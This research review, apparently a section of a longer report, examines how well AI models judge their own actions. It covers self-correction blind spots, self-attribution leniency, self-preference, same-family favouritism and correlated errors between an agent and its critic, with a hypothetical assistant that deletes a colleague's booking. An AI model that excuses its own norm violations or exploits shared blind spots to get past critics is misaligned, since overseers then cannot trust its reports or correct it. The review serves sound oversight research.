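On a set of very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error appeared to be its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. Comparing the two rates separates the blind spot from a lack of knowledge, because an error the model can't correct in either place doesn't add to the gap between them.

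The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B, which can run in either mode, recovered from an error in its own turn 11.7% of the time without reasoning and 84.3% with it.

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training data rarely shows anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. People who write example answers for a model leave out mistakes and corrections. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several training sets. The median example contained none in five ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models.

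To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved in mathematics even though over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, so it seems to have learned a habit rather than the subject. It also became somewhat worse at correcting users' errors, which makes the reduction look a little larger than it was. Most of the gain was still real, because on the easy questions its share of correct answers after an error of its own rose from 13.6% to 61.9%.

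A much simpler intervention worked even better. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These models evidently could correct the errors but needed a cue to do so.

Tsui also looked for a mechanism inside two small models. For each model, Tsui subtracted the average internal activity for errors in the user's message from the average for errors in the model's own turn. The difference is a direction that represents whose turn the error is in. Pushing Llama's activity away from "own turn" along this direction while it processed its own error raised correct answers on school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A push of equal size in a random direction had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

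In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) instead attribute the blind spot to errors that grow as they pass through the network, but their formula implies that adding any word would eliminate the blind spot.

### Why planted errors matter in one experiment and not the other

Tsui planted all the errors, so this was an off-policy test, and the effect was large. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often vanished off-policy. Both results can be right because the experiments measured different behaviour. Tsui did not ask the models to check anything, so they succeeded only if they volunteered a correction. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate a particular action. A model may say nothing about a planted error in its own turn and still judge it fairly when asked.

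The results on reasoning may differ for a similar reason. A model that reasons at length about a calculation can redo it and replace the answer. When the model rates the risk of its own patch, it has no calculation to redo, and it can just as easily use the extra reasoning to defend the patch.

However, asking a model to check its reasoning doesn't remove the gap by itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in a model's own reasoning on maths and logic problems, then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any result that looked wrong. In other versions, they also repeated the wrong result, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

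Qwen2.5-72B named and rejected an error 16.7% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and 70% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 0% to 93.3% when the error also appeared as a user's message. Presenting the error as coming from an outside source raised the rate significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

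Repetition doesn't explain the effect, since a second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. When the researchers replaced the audit instruction with a general warning, "Previous thoughts may contain errors", Qwen flagged the mistake only 3.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has trouble picking out a claim in its own reasoning as something separate that it can reject.

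The three sets of results may fit together because the critics were given more or less specific things to judge. A question about "the above patch" identifies the target, so the model rates a patch it didn't write fairly reasonably even when it appears in the model's own turn, and is lenient only towards work it really produced. When told to audit everything, the model has to find the suspect claim itself, and it misses planted errors. This is a guess, because none of the three studies varied all of these conditions together. If it is right, Ruth should ask "Was it acceptable to delete Anders's 2 p.m. booking?" rather than "Did you do anything you shouldn't have?", though she would have to know about the deletion first.

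There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues used only 30 problems per combination, and they chose problems on which the model had already failed to correct the error unprompted. They also counted a success only when the model explicitly rejected the wrong claim. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, and they did so about as often whether the error appeared as their own or came from an outside source.

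A silent correction is usually enough in mathematics, but often not when an assistant has violated a norm. If the assistant quietly restores Anders's booking, Anders still thinks he has lost the room, and a supervisor who searches the log for admitted violations will find nothing.

### What a fresh context can and can't fix

The obvious remedy for this leniency is to copy the action and its history into a new conversation and ask the model to judge it there. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, and their baseline format tests it. In the code-correctness setting, the baseline ratings stayed much the same whether or not the critic had written the code. The remedy removes most of the leniency and requires only a second call to the same model.

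The wording of the new prompt still matters. In one version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues showed Qwen a wrong claim as a memory entry. Qwen normally adopted the claim 3.3% of the time, but this rose to 70% when one sentence told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it. Similarly, introducing an action in a fresh conversation as "the approved calendar change" could bring back much of the leniency that the fresh conversation was meant to remove.

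A fresh context can't give a model knowledge it lacks. In addition to the planted errors, Tsui collected errors that three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made in maths and factual questions and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. They could therefore have caught at least that share of the errors, but they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

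Those percentages probably understate how well a model would do as a critic, because the models had to find the right answer and a critic only has to notice that something is wrong. Some of the problems were at olympiad level, and without the two hardest sets the models corrected 10.5–12.5% of their errors in mathematics. Models of that size are also far weaker than those companies now use as agents.

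Stronger models still have this limit. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished pieces of code without knowing who had written them. Some of the code was the critic's own. Each wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request, so a critic that guessed would be right half the time. The models were right 53% of the time. The study tested judgments of code correctness, not norm compliance.

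Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

This is far from the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context. The difference is probably due in large part to which errors the critics saw. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in a single attempt. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment could run the code and write their own tests, and they submitted it once they believed it was finished, so the wrong code that reached the critics had already passed the agents' own checks. The same is true of the violations a critic would see in a real office, because a capable agent will have avoided or repaired its more obvious ones before anyone else looks.

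Ignorance can also explain why a fresh session helped so little in Song's experiments with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found 27.1% of the errors in a fresh session and 28.3% in the original conversation, so it missed more than 70% either way. Its findings were more often correct in the fresh session (31.5% compared with 26.2%). The planted errors also weren't the model's own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues often found little leniency in such cases.

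In an office, ignorance often means not knowing the local rule. If Ruth's assistant believes that an empty-looking booking is free to take, it will still believe that in a new conversation, and another model could easily share the belief. Pasting the office's booking policy into the new conversation would help more than the new conversation alone.

### Why fixed examples flatter a self-critic

Developers usually test a critic on a fixed collection of actions that people have already labelled as acceptable or not, which saves on labelling and gives every critic the same cases. But this doesn't test how well a critic judges its own actions in the conversation where it took them. Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for both self-attributing formats when the actions came from elsewhere (off-policy), compared with 0.92 and 0.89 when the critic had taken the actions itself (on-policy).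 A developer who ran only the off-policy test would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation.

The error also affects where the developer sets the threshold. Suppose an office takes 100 recorded violations by other companies' assistants, writes each into an earlier turn of its own assistant, and asks that assistant to rate the risk. The assistant rates 95 at 6 or higher, so the office blocks actions with those ratings and expects to miss 5% of violations. In live use, the assistant rates its own violations two points lower. If 40 of the 95 had scored 6 or 7, violations like them now score 4 or 5 and go through, which raises the miss rate to 45%.

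Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch these violations again, but it would also block more harmless actions. The bias is stronger for bad work, at least in code, so the violations' ratings have fallen closer to those of harmless actions. If both had fallen by two points, the lower threshold would separate them as well as the original one did without the bias.

Testing on a fixed collection can overstate how well a critic detects violations, even when it works in a fresh context. The collection contains violations from other sources, including many that this model would never commit because it recognises them as wrong. The model's own violations include more of the ones it doesn't recognise. Li and colleagues removed this source of overestimation in ODCV-Bench by testing models on their own violations.

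A realistic test would let the agent work, ask for its verdict in the same format the finished product will use, and have someone else decide which actions were violations. This is slow when violations are rare, and each new version of the agent needs new labels. Khullar and colleagues used hidden comments to induce insecure code, so they didn't have to wait for violations, but their tasks were short and simple. They didn't test long agent runs, in which software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. An agent that reads "booked a room for Ruth" in such a summary may no longer treat the deletion as its own, but it may also no longer know that the deletion happened.

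## Do models favour their own outputs, and when is that a mistake?

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. It differs from self-attribution bias, where a model rates the same action more favourably when it appears in the model's own turn. In tests of self-preference, a model judges different outputs, some its own and some by other models or people, usually without being told who wrote each one.

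Suppose Ruth's company runs two assistants on different models, and both get the same request for a room. One deletes Anders's booking, and the other writes to Anders first. The office manager pastes both logs into a new conversation and asks the model behind the assistant that deleted the booking which log shows better conduct. Nothing marks the deletion as the model's own earlier turn, so the model can't be lenient for that reason. If it still picks the deletion, the cause must be something in the log that a new conversation doesn't remove, such as familiar phrasing or a course of action the model rates as acceptable.

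Most of the research covers summaries, exam questions, code and medical answers, so it bears on norm violations only indirectly.

### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. All three favoured their own summaries and could, to some extent, recognise them. GPT-4 correctly identified its own 73.5% of the time.

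To test whether recognition leads to preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, and Llama 2 didn't respond to them on either.

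Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer an explanation that doesn't require recognition. It relies on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A model builds its text from tokens it finds probable, so its own writing tends to have low perplexity for it. The proposal is that models overrate whatever reads as familiar, and their own writing is simply the most familiar text around.

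Wataoka and colleagues compared models' verdicts with human ones on pairs of chatbot replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. That gap was the largest among eight models, three of which had a negative gap, meaning they underrated their own replies. Of six open models, four favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the model had written the reply. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they never tested whether perplexity explains the strongest bias.

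Later work hasn't settled why models favour their own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models rank one another's medical answers. Showing which model wrote each answer made self-preference about 8% weaker, which is hard to explain if models favour answers because they know they wrote them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference tracked a model's ability to recognise its own text more closely than it tracked perplexity, the opposite of what Wataoka and colleagues would predict. Whatever the cause, removing the model's name from a log is unlikely to make a critic impartial.

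### What happens over rounds of revision

A model can overrate its own work more as it repeatedly critiques and revises it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this over ten rounds in *Pride and Prejudice*, partly on translations from Yoruba to English. Each model and a human rater scored the translations from −25 to 0 (perfect). GPT-4 initially overrated its translations by 8.1 points on average, and by 14.6 in the tenth round. Gemini went from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5 from 19.6 to 21.9. The human scores did not measurably improve.

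One sentence in the test was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first translation described four healthy rats developing diabetes. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". Its score for its own translation rose from −11 to 0. The human rater scored both the first and final versions −11 because the translation still said the rats had developed diabetes.

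It's not clear how much of this growth is favouritism. The loop kept a revision only when the model scored it higher than the version before. An impartial but erratic judge would also become increasingly overoptimistic under that rule, because it would keep the versions it happened to overrate. The same thing happens when a model picks its best attempt from a batch. Llama 2 overrated a single translation by 8.8 points, but the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9. To show favouritism, Xu and colleagues would have needed the models to apply the same rule to translations from another source.

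Their paraphrasing test comes closer. Three models rewrote another system's translations in their own words. This made the translations worse, yet all three models overrated the results. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, and the third model had overrated them by less.

The loop worked much better with outside feedback. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments from a tool that could see the correct translation but reported only each error's location, type and severity. After two revisions, GPT-4 had corrected its error about the mice, so here too the model was better at repairing an error than at finding it. Without such feedback, an assistant that keeps rewriting its account of the cancelled booking until it is satisfied could end up with a smoother account of the same violation.

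### When a model has good reason to prefer itself

A strong model may prefer its own output because that output is better, in which case the preference isn't a mistake. Early studies had trouble ruling this out because they had models judge summaries, and there is no answer key for which of two summaries is better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where an answer key or a test settles who is right. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers concentrated on disputes in which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and asked two things about each judge:

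- When it picked its own answer, how often was that answer correct?
- When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, how often did it still pick its own?

On the mathematics problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model did very well on the first measure, scoring 96.6%. On the second, it backed its own wrong answer 86% of the time. Stronger models tended to score higher on both measures.

The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, the judge has the right answer 960 times and picks it every time. In the other 40 it has the wrong answer, and it picks that 34 times. Its preference for its own answers is then justified in 960 of 994 cases, or 96.6%, even though it picks its own answer in 85% of the cases where it is wrong. The 96.6% may satisfy someone ranking models on a leaderboard, but the 85% matters far more for a critic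 of violations, whose job is to catch the 40 bad cases.

Still, the 86% figure doesn't measure favouritism alone. A model that answers 12 when the correct answer is 15 might well judge 12 correct whoever had written it.

### A control for poor judgment

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for exactly this, which they call the evaluator-quality baseline. It works as follows:

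1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, according to an answer key or a neutral panel.
2. Have the judge compare the two, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference.
4. Have the judge compare that answer with the reference, and record the probability that it votes for the third model's answer.
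5. Subtract the second probability from the first. Average the difference over all such questions, and test whether it is reliably above zero.

In step 4 the judge has no answer of its own to favour, but the question is one it got wrong, so any remaining error comes from poor judgment. Roytburg and colleagues applied this method to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The table below shows some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

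| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

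Poor judgment accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% as possible favouritism. The abstract's wording of the 89.6% figure is confusing, but the conclusion and the conference's plain-language summary both attribute most of the effect to poor judgment. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The original result, on news summaries, held up least well. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary, though GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and a different referee might have disagreed.

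The 10.4% can make the bias look smaller than it is, because it is a share of all votes for bad answers, and even a badly biased judge makes many of its mistakes for reasons other than self-preference. On the knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B was about one and a half times as likely to back a wrong answer when the answer was its own. Larger models were also more likely to still prefer their own answers after the correction, but they make so few mistakes that some of these figures are based on very few questions, such as 20 for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics.

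A model may accept a violation in its own work because it favours that work or because it can't tell good from bad on this kind of case. If an office uses a different model as the critic, that should help with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if the new model knows more.

Chen and colleagues found that letting a judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference. The benefit was inconsistent under the new control, and the Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they reasoned first. Pombal and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort didn't help in a test of whether answers followed instructions. An office probably shouldn't rely on telling a self-critic to think carefully first to make it fair.

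### One answer, eight judges

Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge and changed the answer. Ansari and colleagues did the reverse. Their eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the measure is

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own author}$$

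Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answers higher than the outsiders did. The average difference was 1.22 places, and it was positive for every model, from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often a model ranks itself above its rivals would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 did so 99.4% of the time, but the outsiders also ranked its answers best, so its bias was only 0.97.

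We can't tell from these numbers who was right, because doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers. The model that wrote an answer could be the better judge of it. More likely, a model uses the same idea of a good answer when it writes and when it grades. Likewise, the assistant that takes empty-looking bookings to be free would approve its own decision to delete them, even without any favouritism.

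### Yes-or-no verdicts

A critic of norm compliance usually judges whether a single action breaks a rule, rather than ranking eight answers. Pombal and colleagues studied such verdicts using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. For criteria that an output failed, they measured how much more often a judge wrongly passed its own output than the outputs of unrelated models.

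On the writing instructions, eleven of twelve judges favoured their own outputs, but the preference was statistically clear for only two. The effects on code were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so a few errors can produce such a ratio. Also, when GPT-5's code fails a test, it is often because GPT-5 missed a case, and it may miss the same case as a judge. The evaluator-quality baseline would have addressed this problem. Pombal and colleagues sorted the code by how hard it was to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 wherever there were cases to compare. But they measured hardness across all twelve judges, which is a poor guide to which cases GPT-5 finds hard.

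Judges favoured their own outputs considerably more when choosing between two outputs than when checking one against criteria. An agent that drafts several plans and picks the best therefore runs a greater risk than one that checks a single plan against the booking policy.

### Critics from the same family

An office that distrusts self-critique might use a sibling, meaning another model from the same developer's series. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested whether siblings are neutral. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and trained human raters and the same nine models scored the answers. The researchers then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

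$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + b_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{sibling's answer}]$$

where $S$ is the human score, $a_j$ is how generous judge $j$ is in general and $b_j$ is how closely it follows the human raters. Each bracket equals 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. So $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives itself, and $\lambda_F$ the bonus it gives a sibling, for work that people rated equally good.

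GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured those of other models in their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges did not favour other models in their families, and the small Llama 3 8B was biased against its own outputs. Self-preference raised scores by only about 0.02, when most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but that is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

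Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did find family favouritism in Llama, as well as in Qwen, Gemma and Yi, in a test where no model judged its own answers. If a Qwen judge supports Qwen answers more than other answers, that may just mean Qwen writes good answers. In their data, this comparison tracked answer quality almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). They therefore compared the support that the same answers got from judges in the writer's family and from other judges. Judges from the same family gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support, and this difference remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset.

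Same-family text was also about twice as predictable to the judges per token. Accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%, which supports the familiarity explanation, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that it proves it. The bonus was modest next to the judges' other flaws. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, reports no detectable favouritism in any of three model families after subtracting the human scores and the consensus of the other judges. A sibling model may still be a useful critic, especially if it is more capable than the agent, but the office can't assume it is neutral just because it has a different name.

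### Accepting a correction

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, argue that self-related bias depends on the task. They interpret earlier work as showing that the bias is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text and weaker when they select among candidate answers. They added a previously untested case, in which a model decides whether to accept a correct fix to its own draft.

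The drafts broke simple instructions, such as to write everything in capitals, and a program confirmed that each fix worked. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the fix in the same conversation, while a model from another family decided in a new one. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good fixes and the outside models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outside models varied a lot in strictness, so the test could have missed a modest bias. The models were also mid-tier.

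The result is encouraging for a setup in which a separate critic proposes fixes and the original model decides whether to accept them. The models didn't have to find the fault themselves, because the proposed fix pointed to it. If the same holds for norms, Ruth's assistant might readily accept "restore the booking and ask Anders first" from a separate critic, even if it would never have raised the matter itself. Nobody has tested this, and more would be at stake than with some capital letters, because accepting the fix could leave Ruth without a room.

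### Verdicts on safety and ethics

Few studies measure whether models favour their own outputs when judging something like compliance with norms, and their results are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, has several leading models judge responses that include their own. The raw failure rates show no strong sign that judges are more lenient towards models from their own family. The benchmark weights its judges' scores unequally, but an equally weighted average, which should be less open to this bias, leads to the same conclusions.

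*MHSafeEval* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model to judge whether chatbots acting as counsellors had said something harmful. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of the turns by GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those by Gemini 2.5. *MHSafeEval* takes this as evidence against favouritism, because favouritism would have raised agreement about OpenAI's models. That reasoning seems backwards, since the judges would agree less if GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards another OpenAI model and the Gemini judge weren't. The low agreement overall is a more pressing problem, because it suggests the judges applied very different standards of harm.

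Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, which may provide the most relevant evidence. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than its general strictness would predict. Across the judges, self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and sending people to emergency care than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe something an answer should not do, which is the form most prohibitions take. However, the study used a majority vote of five models in place of known correct verdicts, so some of the apparent favouritism could be reasonable disagreement.

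That problem is worse for office norms, because outside models may all lack information about a local custom. Someone who knows the office therefore has to label the violations first.

Given such labels, the evaluator-quality baseline would carry over well. ODCV-Bench already records how often models condemn their own violations, but we also need to know how often each model condemns the same violation by a different model, in the same scenario and with the same information. The office should give Ruth's assistant the booking policy if it excuses the deletion of a colleague's booking whoever did it, but should use a different critic, preferably from another model family, if the assistant excuses only its own deletions.

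## How often do agent and critic miss the same violation?

A separate critic adds protection only when the agent's own check has missed a violation. Suppose Ruth's assistant reviews its deletion of Anders's booking and finds nothing wrong. A critic that misses 20% of all violations may miss far more than 20% of those the assistant has already approved, because both may misjudge the same cases. *Error correlation* is how much more often two judges are wrong on the same cases than chance would predict. *False agreement* occurs when both accept something they should have rejected.

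### From miss rates to shared misses

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the rate of false agreement follows exactly from each judge's miss rate and the correlation between their errors. Count only real violations, and let $E_1$ equal 1 when the agent accepts a violation and 0 when it objects. Let $E_2$ record the same for the critic. Their averages are the two miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the false-agreement rate, $FA$, and the covariance is

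$$\text{Cov}(E_1, E_2) = FA - p_1p_2$$

The correlation $\rho$ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so rearranging gives

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra amount that comes from failing on the same cases.

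Suppose the assistant's own check misses 300 of every 1,000 violations. The table shows what happens with different critics. The figures are invented, except for the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26, which Gorbett and colleagues measured on factual and other non-norm claims.

| Critic's overall miss rate | Error correlation | Missed by both, per 1,000 violations | Critic's miss rate on what the agent accepted |
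|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 60 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 126 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 108 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 79 | 26% |
| 27% | 0 | 81 | 27% |

An office that tested its critic on a general collection of violations would expect the critic to miss 20% of those the assistant lets through. At a correlation of 0.36, the critic misses 42% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lets the critic catch 18 more violations per 1,000, while halving its miss rate lets it catch 47 more. As the last row shows, a mediocre critic can do about as well as the accurate one, but only if its errors are independent of the agent's.

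The number of violations that both the agent and the critic miss can't exceed the number that the better judge misses. If the critic misses 10%, both miss at most 100 in every 1,000 violations, however closely the critic's errors follow the agent's. A critic that is less accurate than the agent might add nothing. For example, it could miss 40% of violations, including every one that the agent misses.

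### Does another model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive. None of the claims concerned norm violations.

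The researchers read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. The correlations in the table above come from one type of probe. They averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With another type of probe, the averages were 0.42 and 0.35.

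Two models from the same family both accepted false claims about as often as two models from different families. With the first type of probe, the rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the second type, they were 8.4% and 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

Part of the explanation is that two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. But removing them didn't reveal a large benefit from cross-family pairing. The first probe still showed a gain of about one point, which disappeared among pairs of similar size, and the second showed none. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly doesn't prevent much false agreement.

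Accuracy had a clearer effect. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' "Yes" answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

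This is a simplified version of an agent and its critic. The models judged fixed claims without written reasoning, and neither had produced what it was judging. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's output.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement requires knowing which actions were violations, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about both separately. In one pair, for example, the first statement puts the number 61 below 72 and the second puts it above. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody has checked which. If two models both accept both statements, they have made the same error.

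Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true statement. The check identifies these 6 shared errors with certainty, so the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so they look the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip and prove that no number of unlabelled verdicts is enough to determine how common it is.

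The check certified 71–98% of false agreement in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models answering "Yes" to nearly everything, which produces contradictions. With that bias corrected, the check certified 30–78%. For probes trained on both statements of each pair, it certified as little as 5% on one dataset. Training a judge to be consistent therefore removes contradictions that would have exposed its errors.

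The same check could work on some norms. An office could ask both the assistant and the critic whether the assistant was entitled to delete Anders's booking, then ask each in a new conversation whether the assistant needed his permission first. If both answered yes each time, the contradiction would expose a shared error. But the check would miss the error if both believed that empty-looking bookings are free, because both would answer yes and then no. The check also requires exactly one of the statements to be true, which isn't the case if the office has never decided whether permission is needed.

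Reviewers can still look for shared errors among the actions both judges accepted, starting with those where either judge was least sure. For the second type of probe, this ordering had an AUROC of 0.77 and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A more accurate judge detected shared errors best, and combining the internal activity of both models worked no better than using one model's alone.

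### Similar models make similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at over 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. When two models both got a question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a harder set of questions from Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

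Models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. Models can also be closely related without this being public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public explanation.

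The false-agreement formula requires how often two critics are wrong together, so the 60% can't be used as $\rho$. That figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A verdict on a violation has only one wrong answer, accepting it, so two critics that both miss a violation always agree.

Kim and colleagues also used each model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. A judge passes a wrong answer if it made the same mistake. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

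Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are in a way that allows for their accuracy. This is necessary because good models agree often just by being right. Their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{exp}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer.

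The researchers then had nine models judge written answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. The largest Qwen2.5 model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

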